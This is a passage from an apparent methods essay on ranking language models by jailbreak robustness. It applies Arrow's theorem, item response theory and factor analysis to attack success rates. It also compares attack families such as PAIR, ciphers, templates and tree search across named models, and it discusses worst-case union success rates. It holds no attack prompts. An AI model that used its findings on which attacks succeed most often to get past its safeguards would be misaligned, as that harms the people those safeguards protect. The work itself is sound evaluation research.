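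Sen's result changes the question from one about voting to one about measurement, namely whether a point on PAIR is equivalent to a point on Cipher. Deniz and colleagues required all their metrics to lie on a common scale from 0 to 1, so that different units would not distort the combined scores. Sharing a range does not make the scores comparable, though, because PAIR scores whole searches and the other two tests score single responses. Suppose again, as a rough illustration, that PAIR made 20 independent attempts per request, each equally likely to succeed. A model that withstood a share s of whole searches would then withstand a share s^(1/20) of single attempts. The table shows how the mean and the minimum change if we express PAIR scores per attempt.

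| Model | PAIR, per search | PAIR, per attempt | Mean, before → after | Minimum, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 → 98.1 | 75.0 → 96.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 95.3 | 78.1 → 97.2 | 38.0 → 95.3 |
| Grok 4 | 23.0 | 92.9 | 73.2 → 96.5 | 23.0 → 92.9 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.0 | 95.6 | 70.5 → 88.8 | 41.0 → 71.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 92.3 | 70.4 → 94.4 | 20.0 → 92.3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.4 → 47.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

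Both versions of the PAIR column run from 0 to 100 and rank the models identically. But switching from one to the other takes Gemini 3 from a near tie with Claude-3.5 to a lead of almost six points on the mean, and drops Claude-3.5 from second to fifth on the minimum. GPT-5 stays first on both. The mean and the minimum are only as meaningful as the choice between counting searches and counting attempts, which is rarely discussed on leaderboards.

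When one test's scores are spread so widely that it dominates the mean, Zhang and Hardt compare that test to a dictator. They also note that a five-point gain may be easy on one test and hard on another, so averaging favors models that improve on the easy one.

Despite these problems, Sen's escape from Arrow's theorem is still available for jailbreak tests. Unlike most benchmark scores, a success rate has a natural unit, the share of harmful requests on which an attacker gets what they want. If a tester uses the same requests, judge and attempt budget for every attack, a percentage point represents the same number of successful harmful requests whichever attack is used. It may not represent the same amount of harm, because a model that answers in cipher may give a poorer answer than one that answers a persuasive request in plain English. A judge that grades usefulness can reduce that difference.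 A tester can therefore build a common scale, and the table of six models shows results obtained without one.

### Restricted domains

The second way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop universal domain, the requirement that a rule work for every conceivable table of results. A rule for jailbreak results only has to work for the tables that real models and attacks produce. Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that guarantee a consistent ranking by majority, and test how often these occur in benchmark data.

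The best-known pattern is single-peakedness. A table is single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a line so that, on each test, the ranking falls steadily as we move away from the best model in either direction. On the MMLU subject of human aging, for example, three models fit on a line in this order: a later version of GPT-4, an earlier version of GPT-4, and GPT-3.5. The later GPT-4 ranks first on accuracy, the earlier GPT-4 on brevity, and GPT-3.5 on speed. The majority ranking is still consistent, with the earlier GPT-4 first and GPT-3.5 second.

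A single-peaked table cannot produce a majority cycle. Among any three models in such a table, no attack ranks the middle one last, because a ranking that falls away from its peak reaches the middle model before at least one of the ends. But in a cycle, each model comes last under some attack. In the cycle where a majority of attacks rank A above B, a majority rank B above C, and a majority rank C above A, the first two majorities overlap, so at least one attack has the order A, B, C, which puts C last. The same argument applied to the other two pairs of majorities gives an attack that puts A last and one that puts B last.

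Gordienko and colleagues also examine two other patterns. In a group-separable table, any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that every test ranks all of one group above all of the other, though which group ranks higher can vary by test. In a distance-restricted table, any two tests order at most one pair of models differently. The earlier pattern and group separability guarantee a consistent majority ranking when the number of tests is odd, while distance restriction guarantees one for any number of tests from three up.

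### How often majorities are consistent

The MMLU data come from HELM, which records several metrics for each model. Gordienko and colleagues used four versions of accuracy, which differ in how strictly an answer must match the correct one, plus running time and answer length. Searching over sets of three metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across 83 sets of models and all combinations of three to six metrics, 93.65% of majority rankings were consistent, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

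The first result shows that cycles exist nearly everywhere if one looks for them, and the second shows that a typical comparison doesn't contain one. But the second figure depends on how similar the metrics are, so it is less reassuring than it looks.

| Three metrics | Single-peaked (%) | Transitive majority (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39 | 99.94 |
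| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79 | 80.84 |

Two nearly identical accuracy metrics determine the majority whatever the third metric is, so the majority ranking is almost certain to be transitive. When the three metrics differ, the share of majority rankings that are transitive falls to 80.84%. Three random rankings produce a transitive majority 94% of the time for three models and 83% for four, and the average is roughly 82% for the mix of set sizes in this study. Majority rankings based on different metrics were therefore no more likely to be transitive than those based on random rankings.

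A jailbreak suite with ten versions of one template would look like the first row, and a suite with one attack from each family might look more like the last. The study measures knowledge, speed and brevity, so it offers no direct evidence about jailbreak suites, and there is no obvious reason for resistance to ciphers to trade off against resistance to persuasion the way accuracy trades off against speed. Deniz and colleagues found only one cycle among the twenty models they tested, which suggests that jailbreak results may contain fewer cycles.

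### A diagnostic for a finished table

Gordienko and colleagues use these results to derive a procedure for ranking by majority. The evaluator first tests whether the table has one of the three patterns. If it doesn't, the evaluator checks directly whether the majority results form a consistent ranking. If they don't, the next step is to look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, the evaluator reports the Smith set, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it, and chooses within that group according to the application's priorities.

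Seven classifiers were compared by accuracy and two measures of computing time on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. The patterns are sufficient for a consistent ranking but far from necessary, since only 4 datasets had one of them and 40 gave a consistent ranking. Of the other 40 datasets, 21 had a classifier that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of classifiers.

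The six-model table also has consistent majority results without fitting any of the three patterns. It isn't single-peaked, because GPT-5, Claude-3.5 and Grok 4.1 each come last of the three on one attack. It isn't group-separable, because GPT-5, Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 each come second of the three on one attack, so no two of them form a fixed group. PAIR and Jailbroken disagree on three pairs, which rules out the third pattern.

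A consistent ranking can still depend on tiny gaps between models, as this one does, so Gordienko and colleagues recommend also testing how much the result changes with the choice of questions. For cases where the ranking was consistent across accuracy, time and length, they randomly resampled the MMLU questions 10,000 times per subject. The winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%.

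For all twenty models in the jailbreak table, the procedure produces a shortlist of four. Qwen3.5-122B beats 18 models and ties with Qwen3.5-35B, so no model beats every other. The Smith set contains those two plus Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each of the four beats each of the other sixteen, including Claude Haiku 4.5. A buyer learns that these four models lead on the three attacks and that majority voting can't fully order them. This is more accurate than ranking them from one to four, because their PAIR scores differ by at most one point.

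### Diversity against stability

Arrow's theorem shows that a conflict is possible but not how large it is. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is 1 minus Kendall's W, so it is 0 if all tests rank the models identically. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can shift after a change that should be irrelevant.

For the eleven benchmarks that rank by win rate, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would most change the order at the top. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the length of the ranking or more. For seven benchmarks that rank by average score, they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that test. Sensitivity,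 measured by the share of pairs of models whose order reversed, rose with diversity, with a correlation of 0.61 for win rates and 0.96 for averages.

The benchmarks ranged from SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, where no model could move by more than a third of the ranking, to the OpenLLM leaderboard, with a diversity of 0.82, where a model could move by 86% of it. These are worst cases that a search algorithm found, so an ordinary new entry would change the ranking much less.

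In jailbreak tests, an inaccurate judge can have much the same effect as the random answers. If its errors affect all models alike, it shrinks the gaps between their scores on an attack and so reduces that attack's influence on the mean. A leaderboard that used a good judge for templates and a poor one for encoded replies would unintentionally give ciphers less weight.

The comparison of 13 attacks by Xu and colleagues has a diversity of 0.47 on Zhang and Hardt's measure, between the two extremes. Adding attacks from new families to such a suite covers more of what attackers do, but testers should expect it to make the ranking more sensitive to these choices. The ranking is then unstable because the models resist different attacks, and dropping the new attacks would only hide that.

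### Attacks as measurements

One can also object to the comparison with voting, because Arrow's conditions protect voters, who have a right to equal influence, and jailbreak attacks have no such right. If an auditor lets PAIR decide the ranking because they believe adaptive search best predicts what a determined attacker will do, they are making a judgement about evidence and treating no one unfairly.

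IIA is also less appealing for safety rankings than for elections, where a voter's opinion of a third candidate is no reason to change the order of the first two. An attack's results on other models can show how reliable the attack is. If GPT-3.5 appears more robust than every recent model under one attack, the attack's judge or code may be faulty, and a tester has good reason to give that attack less weight when comparing any other pair of models. Statistical methods that estimate each test's quality from all the models' results violate IIA for this reason.

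The objection barely affects weak Pareto. If A is more robust than B against every attack, a ranking that puts B above A needs a very unusual defence. The requirement of a complete order is easier to give up, since a regulator with a pass mark or a buyer with a shortlist doesn't need every pair of models ranked. Dominance then meets all the other conditions, but it leaves eight of the 15 pairs in the six-model table unranked.

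But the objection works only if the attacks all measure the same thing. If they represent risks to different people, fairness matters again. For a company with customers who write in Spanish and others who write in English, attacks in the two languages measure different risks, rather than giving two noisy readings of one quantity. If the English results determine the ranking, it doesn't reflect the risk to the Spanish-speaking customers. The case for treating attacks as measurements therefore depends on whether their results reflect a single underlying quantity, which Arrow's theorem can't establish.

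## Whether one underlying trait explains robustness

A latent trait is an unobserved property of each model, such as general robustness, that causes its scores against every attack. If there is such a trait, a ranking estimates which models have more of it. Psychologists have long tested similar claims about intelligence and personality, and several research groups have applied psychologists' methods to language models.

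### From a trait to a score

Item response theory (IRT) puts the idea into mathematical form. Examiners use it to estimate a pupil's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. In a jailbreak test, the pupil is a model m, the question is an attack prompt j, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, gives the probability of a safe response as

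P = σ(θₘ − bⱼ),

where θₘ is the model's trait, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose trait equals the difficulty has an even chance of responding safely. The two-parameter model adds a slope aⱼ, which sets how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones:

P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)).

Suppose a prompt has difficulty 1, model A has a trait value of 2 and model B has a trait value of 0. With a slope of 1, A responds safely 73% of the time and B 27%. With a slope of 3, the figures are 95% and 5%, and with a slope of 0.2 they are 55% and 45%. The slope changes the size of the gap, but A responds safely more often than B as long as the slope is positive.

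On every prompt, model A is therefore more likely than model B to resist the attack. A robustness score averages over prompts, so A's true score is also higher against every attack, and B can measure higher only through sampling error. This holds for any number of attempts per prompt, as long as the attempts are independent. So a single trait with positive slopes implies one true order of the models, and reversals larger than sampling error are evidence against that explanation.

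A single trait could still explain the scores if some slopes were negative. For example, a more capable model might resist persuasion better but also read ciphers better, which would expose it to cipher attacks. One number could then predict both scores, but it wouldn't measure robustness, because models with higher values would be weaker against some attacks.

### Reversals in the six-model table

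Four of the eight incomparable pairs in the six-model table show reversals that sampling error can't easily explain. The table below gives the first model's lead in points, with the lead in standard errors in brackets. The standard errors are calculated as before, assuming about 100 requests for PAIR and 2,100 responses for Cipher.

| Pair | Lead on PAIR | Lead on Cipher |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 over Grok 4 | 52.00 (8.6) | −2.92 (7.3) |
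| Grok 4.1 over Grok 4 | 15.00 (2.3) | −2.60 (6.8) |
| Claude-3.5 over Grok 4 | 18.00 (2.8) | −28.17 (28) |
| Claude-3.5 over Gemini 3 | 21.00 (3.3) | −24.60 (23) |

Cipher uses each request about four times, and the responses to the same request may be similar. If all four responses always agreed, the standard errors would double, but the smallest Cipher gap would still be 3.4 standard errors. A single trait with positive slopes is therefore very unlikely to have produced these scores, unless the judge made different errors for different models.

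A single trait could still account for part of the variation. In the earlier comparison of 13 attacks on ten models, the average rank correlation between pairs of attacks was 0.49. A trait that correlated at 0.7 with the ranking under each attack would produce that figure, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. About half of the variation in ranks would then come from the trait, and the rest from chance and from strengths or weaknesses against particular attacks.

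Those results are consistent with a single trait that partly explains robustness, but they don't show what that trait is. It could be skill at recognising disguised requests, a general tendency to refuse, the developer's spending on safety, or the model's overall capability.

### One benchmark at a time

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model separately to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 language models on each. Ranking the language models by estimated trait gave almost the same order as ranking them by percentage of safe responses, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

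The trait estimates were most useful for distinguishing between models with high safety scores. On 1,000 red-team prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe responses, compared with one for a score of 0.999.

A good fit of this kind is not evidence that one trait lies behind different benchmarks, because the method assumes a single trait from the start and would give every model a value of θ even if the prompts had little in common. That value also need not measure safety in the ordinary sense. One of the six benchmarks tests knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon, and wrong answers count as safe, so the model rated safest may be the one that knows the least. Spagliardi and colleagues did not test for a trait across benchmarks because they regard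 safety benchmarks as covering different kinds of harm, not one shared competence.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations between many tests. The correlation between a test and a factor is the test's loading, λ. If a single factor produced all the scores, the correlation between tests i and j would be

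rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ.

With three attacks, a one-factor model has three loadings to fit to three correlations, so we can solve for the loadings but have no correlations left over to test the model. Four attacks would allow a test because they give six correlations for four loadings. The rank correlations in the six-model table give loadings of 0.57 for PAIR, 1.34 for Jailbroken and 0.15 for Cipher. A loading is the correlation between an attack and the factor, so it can't exceed 1. One factor therefore can't reproduce these figures, but correlations from six language models are too imprecise for us to draw a conclusion from this.

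Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used far more data in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collecting responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated one trait score for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%.

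The number of factors is uncertain. A standard measure of fit met its usual threshold only with three factors. One version of a test against random data supported three, and another supported two. When the researchers fitted the individual items directly, adding a second factor greatly improved predictions for held-out models, and adding a third improved them less. A criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured two. The researchers firmly conclude only that there are at least two factors, and they use three to describe the results.

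| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks are scored |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness but had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

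The three factors also match the three types of scoring. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests but fall under different factors. AdvBench shares its factor with the only other benchmark scored by matching phrases. The third factor may therefore reflect the scoring method as much as any kind of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, which nobody has yet validated as real properties.

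Most of this evidence comes from direct requests and questions rather than jailbreaks. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests robustness to changes in writing style, is the closest to a jailbreak test. It groups with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which weakly suggests that models that resist one kind of disguise are also stricter in general. But the study doesn't include encodings, multi-turn conversations or adaptive search, so although it is good evidence against a single safety trait, it provides little evidence for or against a robustness trait.

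### Agreement between tests of the same thing

Psychologists check whether a test measures what its name suggests by comparing its results with those of other tests. The results should agree with those from tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of other properties (discriminant validity). Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out this approach in 1959 and warned that two tests can agree because they use the same method, such as a questionnaire.

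Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer format had distorted the rankings. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed with others of the same kind. Benchmarks for refusal agreed much less consistently, with many correlations close to zero or negative.

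The researchers also tested whether a single trait could predict individual responses on two benchmarks as accurately as a separate trait for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a random safe response above a random unsafe one. Using separate traits raised AUC by an average of 0.021 when both benchmarks measured refusal, 0.012 when both measured capability, and 0.062 when one measured refusal and the other over-refusal. By this measure, a shared refusal trait predicts responses fairly well, so the weak rank correlations don't show that refusal benchmarks have nothing in common.

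Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones (over-refusal) require different traits, or opposite ends of one trait. If strictness causes much of the agreement in how different jailbreak attacks rank models, then models rank higher partly for being cautious with harmless users.

How similarly two benchmarks ranked models appeared to depend more on the scoring method than on the concept tested. In a regression on pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a language-model judge and −0.058 for sharing a concept. But all the benchmarks with such a judge tested refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version, was scored without one. The effect of the judge is therefore almost impossible to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The multiple-choice version did produce rankings more like those of other multiple-choice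 tests, but this is only a single case in support of the idea that scoring method matters.

Only one of the refusal benchmarks, a task from the SG-Bench suite, is labelled as a jailbreak test, so Desai and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence about attacks. The results do give reason to doubt that any two tests labelled "refusal" are interchangeable. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are poorly constructed, since a safety concept may have several parts.

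### How reliable an average is

Even without a single trait, an average might give stable differences between models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated this with a generalizability coefficient:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance).

The error variance covers differences between models that would change with other tests or conditions. G is 1 if the average would rank models the same way whichever tests or conditions were used, and 0 if it contains no stable differences between them.

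The calculation used five models and four benchmarks. Each model was run in four ways, directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that split up or coordinate its work. G was 0.251. The estimated variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Together, these figures imply an error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the typical difference between models. Most of the variation came from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

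The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, or from useless to very good, so five models are too few to settle the matter. The estimate rose to 0.58 without one benchmark and fell to zero when Gringras restored data that the main analysis had excluded. Gringras concludes that the data don't justify using a composite to decide on deployment. This claim is weaker than saying the composite is unreliable, and the evidence supports it better.

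The four benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and none involves jailbreaks. There was little reason to expect one trait behind all four. The average over 13 jailbreak attacks had an estimated reliability of about 0.93, so the low figure for mixed safety benchmarks shouldn't be applied to jailbreak suites.

### General capability as the explanation

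Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. If this is also true of jailbreak benchmarks, a robustness ranking would mostly repeat a capability ranking.

Later results support this for some kinds of safety. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Model rankings on BBQ, a widely used bias test, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ requires models to draw conclusions from short, ambiguous passages, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as prejudice.

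The link between capability and jailbreak resistance looks weak. In their agent-safety audit, Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on two knowledge exams with their resistance to three jailbreak templates. The rank correlation was 0.08 for 21 models and 0.34 for an expanded set of 41, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60 for the larger set. Even a correlation of 0.34 would leave nearly 90% of the variation in ranks unexplained. The developer seemed to matter more, because models from different developers differed considerably in resistance even when their exam results were similar.

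*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a similarly weak correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. It tests whether agents choose harmful tools, not whether they resist jailbreaks, so it is supporting evidence at best.

Three fixed templates are also a narrow test. Capability might make a model more resistant to templates but less resistant to ciphers, and averaging the two results could hide both effects. The evidence rules out capability as the main cause of resistance to these templates, but other attack families still need the same check.

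### Weaknesses that belong to one training run

If robustness were a single trait, two equally robust models would have the same chance of failing on each prompt. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested a close version of this prediction in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 small base models, three trained separately on each of 25 data collections. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, to make 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

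For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the prompts' success rates on the two models and corrected for sampling error. The correlation was 0.984 for two models built on the same base model and 0.811 for two built on separate runs with the same data. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

The models were thus vulnerable to largely the same prompts. But each training run also left its own stable pattern of weaknesses, which differences in one trait can't easily explain. The pattern became clearer when the researchers removed the average effect of each attack template and each harmful request. Models from the same run shared weaknesses to particular combinations of template and request, and models from other runs didn't have these weaknesses.

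Such patterns can change which attack looks strongest. The most successful of 91 templates was the same in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs with the same data. These results are about the ranking of attacks, not of models. The largest models had one billion parameters. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human labels for four models showed a similar difference between runs.

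Luck in training also affected the overall success rate. A single model's rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for models trained on the same data, so a gap of a few points between two developers' models may partly reflect luck. Variation that small couldn't explain the roughly 40-point gap between the Claude and Pixtral families in Ford and colleagues' English tests.

Robustness can also change after training. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models against three attacks under varying operating conditions. In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairs, at least one changed condition gave a higher attack success rate than the default. Some increases would be expected by chance when several conditions are tried, but many were substantial. Any trait estimated from a leaderboard therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration.

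### An index without a trait

A useful score doesn't have to measure one trait. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Desai and colleagues cite it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. It is still useful because a problem with any of the five signs bears on whether a baby needs help.

In statistics, a reflective scale assumes that a trait causes the scores, so its parts should agree. A formative index is defined by its parts, so they don't need to agree, and if two of them always did, one would be redundant. The index has to be justified by its purpose, which determines what it includes and how much each part counts.

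Suppose a company's logs show that 90% of attacks on its service use fixed templates and similar tricks, 8% use ciphers and 2% use adaptive search. If the published scores applied to its service, and each PAIR search counted as one attack, it could expect these numbers of successes per 1,000 attacks:

| Model | Expected successes |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 | 23 |
| Claude-3.5 | 43 |
| Grok 4 | 45 |
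| Gemini 3 | 65 |
| Grok 3 | 325 |

For this company, the ranking has a clear meaning even if resistance to ciphers and resistance to search have nothing in common.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a similar calculation for types of harm. For each type, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of requests for hateful or toxic content, about twice the rate. Requests for hateful or toxic content were also nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high.

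An index weighted only by frequency would give almost no weight to rare requests that could cause a catastrophe, so it also needs a measure of severity. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The defence of composite indices is sound in theory, but few published benchmarks yet provide the justification it requires.

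A combined score is also harder to estimate from a short test when its parts reward opposite behaviors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, so models scored higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. A test of 25 selected items reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, the correlation rose to 0.96, because all three parts now measured strictness. But the reversed version rewards models for refusing harmless requests, which buyers don't want. Although the original version is more useful, its ranking depends on how many unnecessary refusals a buyer would accept to prevent one harmful answer.

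MLCommons' Resilience Gap is a narrower index that measures the increase in unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues report that in version 1.0 of the benchmark, the average unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. Three systems had negative gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain ones. A system that responds unsafely 40% of the time with or without an attack would have a gap of zero, so the gap can't replace the unsafe rate as a basis for ranking.

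### Data that would test for a robustness trait

The comparison of 30 attacks by Fang and colleagues has much of the right design, but its ten models are far too few to reliably estimate the 435 pairwise correlations between attacks. The twenty models that Deniz and colleagues describe in detail were tested on only three attacks, too few to test for a single factor.

A proper test would need the result for every combination of model, attack and request, along with the following:

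- A large panel of models from many developers. Even 134 models left the choice between two and three factors open for eight benchmarks.
- Several attacks from each family, so that the analysis can separate general robustness from resistance to, say, ciphers.
- At least two kinds of judge for every attack, with human labels for a sample, so that shared scoring errors don't look like a trait.
- Harmless requests under the same attack wording, to separate robustness from strictness.
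- A measure of capability, including whether each model can read the encodings in the test.

The prompts should also be neither too easy nor too hard, because attacks that almost always fail or almost always succeed would add little evidence about a model's trait. In the two-parameter model, a prompt's information about the trait is a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the probability of a safe response. A prompt that a model resists half the time is therefore about 25 times as informative as one with the same discrimination that it resists 99% of the time.

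The most useful test would be to estimate the trait for each model from all attack families but one, then use it to predict how the models rank against the family left out. Researchers would repeat this for each family and compare the results with predictions from strictness and capability alone. If the trait predicted better, buyers would have some reason to expect the ranking to hold for a new kind of attack. If it failed only for ciphers, a leaderboard could publish one general score and report ciphers separately.

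## Average, worst case and cost when the attacker chooses

How to combine a model's scores on different attacks depends on who is attacking. A company that knows how often each attack appears in its logs can rank models by an average weighted by those frequencies, even if the scores don't reflect a common trait. That ranking would be little help in predicting how the models would fare against one skilled attacker, who would use whichever attack works best.

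### Casual and determined attackers

Let s(a) be the success rate of attack a against a model, q(a) the share of attackers who use it, and h(a) the average harm that one success does. The expected harm per attack is

Σ q(a) × h(a) × s(a).

Casual users try whatever is in circulation, so q is roughly the same for every model. With equal harm per success, the sum is then a weighted average of the columns. A determined attacker first finds out what works on a particular model, so all the weight falls on the most successful attack. If every success does the same harm h, the expected harm becomes

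h × max s(a),

and the average is irrelevant. Ranking by this quantity is the same as ranking by minimum robustness score.

Either formula gives each model one number, so all the models can be ranked, apart from ties, for a stated distribution of attacks and harms. Someone who expects different attackers may get a different ranking, and both rankings can be right for their own threat models.

Real populations include both casual and determined attackers. Suppose the casual ones follow the mix in the earlier example: 90% templates, 8% ciphers and 2% adaptive search. In 1,000 attacks by each group, casual attackers would succeed 23 times against Grok 4.1 and 43 times against Claude-3.5, while determined attackers would succeed 620 and 590 times. If every success does equal harm, Claude-3.5 is safer only when more than 40% of attackers are determined. If just 1% are determined, Claude-3.5 is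 safer only when each of their successes does more than about 66 times as much harm as a casual attacker's. A difference that large is plausible for weapons but unlikely for insults.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, which could provide a basis for such weights (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The capability grade could inform h and the ease-of-deployment grade could inform q, although ease of deployment is only a rough guide to how many people will use an attack.

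Some leaderboards already specify part of their threat model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models by the chance that an attacker seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. This ranking applies to an attacker who makes one attempt, and the gap could grow or shrink with more attempts.

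Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with one test of common adversarial techniques. It measures how well models answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones, which suits a buyer choosing a general assistant, but it doesn't measure how well a model withstands a determined attacker, who would ignore the attacks that the model resists.

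### The union success rate

The largest single success rate describes an attacker who must use the same attack for every request. An attacker who can switch between attacks does at least as well. The union success rate, U, is the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack in the set succeeds. For k attacks,

max(s₁, …, sₖ) ≤ U ≤ min(1, s₁ + … + sₖ).

The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds is at least the best attack's success rate and at most the sum of all the attacks' rates. It includes every success of the best attack, and it counts a request only once even if several attacks succeed on it.

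Suppose each of three attacks succeeds on 20 of 100 harmful requests against model A, and does the same against model B. On A, all three succeed on the same 20 requests, so an attacker who tries all three gets answers to 20% of the requests. On B, they succeed on three separate sets of 20, so the attacker gets answers to 60%. The two models still have identical rows in a model-by-attack table.

A model can be more robust against every attack and still have the larger union. If each attack succeeded on 25 requests against A instead of 20, B would be more robust against every attack, but A's union would still be only 25% if they all succeeded on the same 25 requests. Success rates for each attack therefore don't always determine the worst-case order. Testers need to run every attack on the same requests and keep the result for each request.

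The bounds are sometimes narrow enough to rank two models. In the six-model table, suppose again that testers tried each request with ten Jailbroken techniques and four ciphers, and that PAIR's results hold for the full set. GPT-5's union is then between 25% and 50%. PAIR alone puts every other model's at 59% or more, so GPT-5 ranks as the most robust however the successes overlap. Grok 3's union is 100%. The ranges for the remaining four all overlap, from 59–100% for Claude-3.5 to 80–100% for Gemini 3, so their order is unknown.

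### Adaptive search against three Claude models

The red-team study *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* shows how far apart the average and the worst case can be. The study added Fable 5.1 in a second round and tested it only against one-shot persuasion and tree search, an adaptive attack that explores several lines of prompts at once. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different vendor, confirmed it. The table gives success rates in percent.

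| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |

Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as fixed templates against Opus 4.8, and more than 100 times as often against Fable 5. Part of this gap comes from how successes were counted, because each request got six template attempts but only one tree search. Even if every template success came from a different request, templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5.

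Templates made up 70% of all attempts against Opus 4.8, which brought the success rate over all attempts down to 2.0%. An attacker who used only tree search would succeed more than four times as often.

For the two attacks that all three models faced, the union is 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5, 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8, and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is the most robust however much the two attacks' successes overlap, but the published totals don't determine the order of the other two. Opus 4.8 has a clearly lower average than Fable 5.1 (5.76% against 8.19%), but their largest single rates differ by 0.23 points, about half a standard error.

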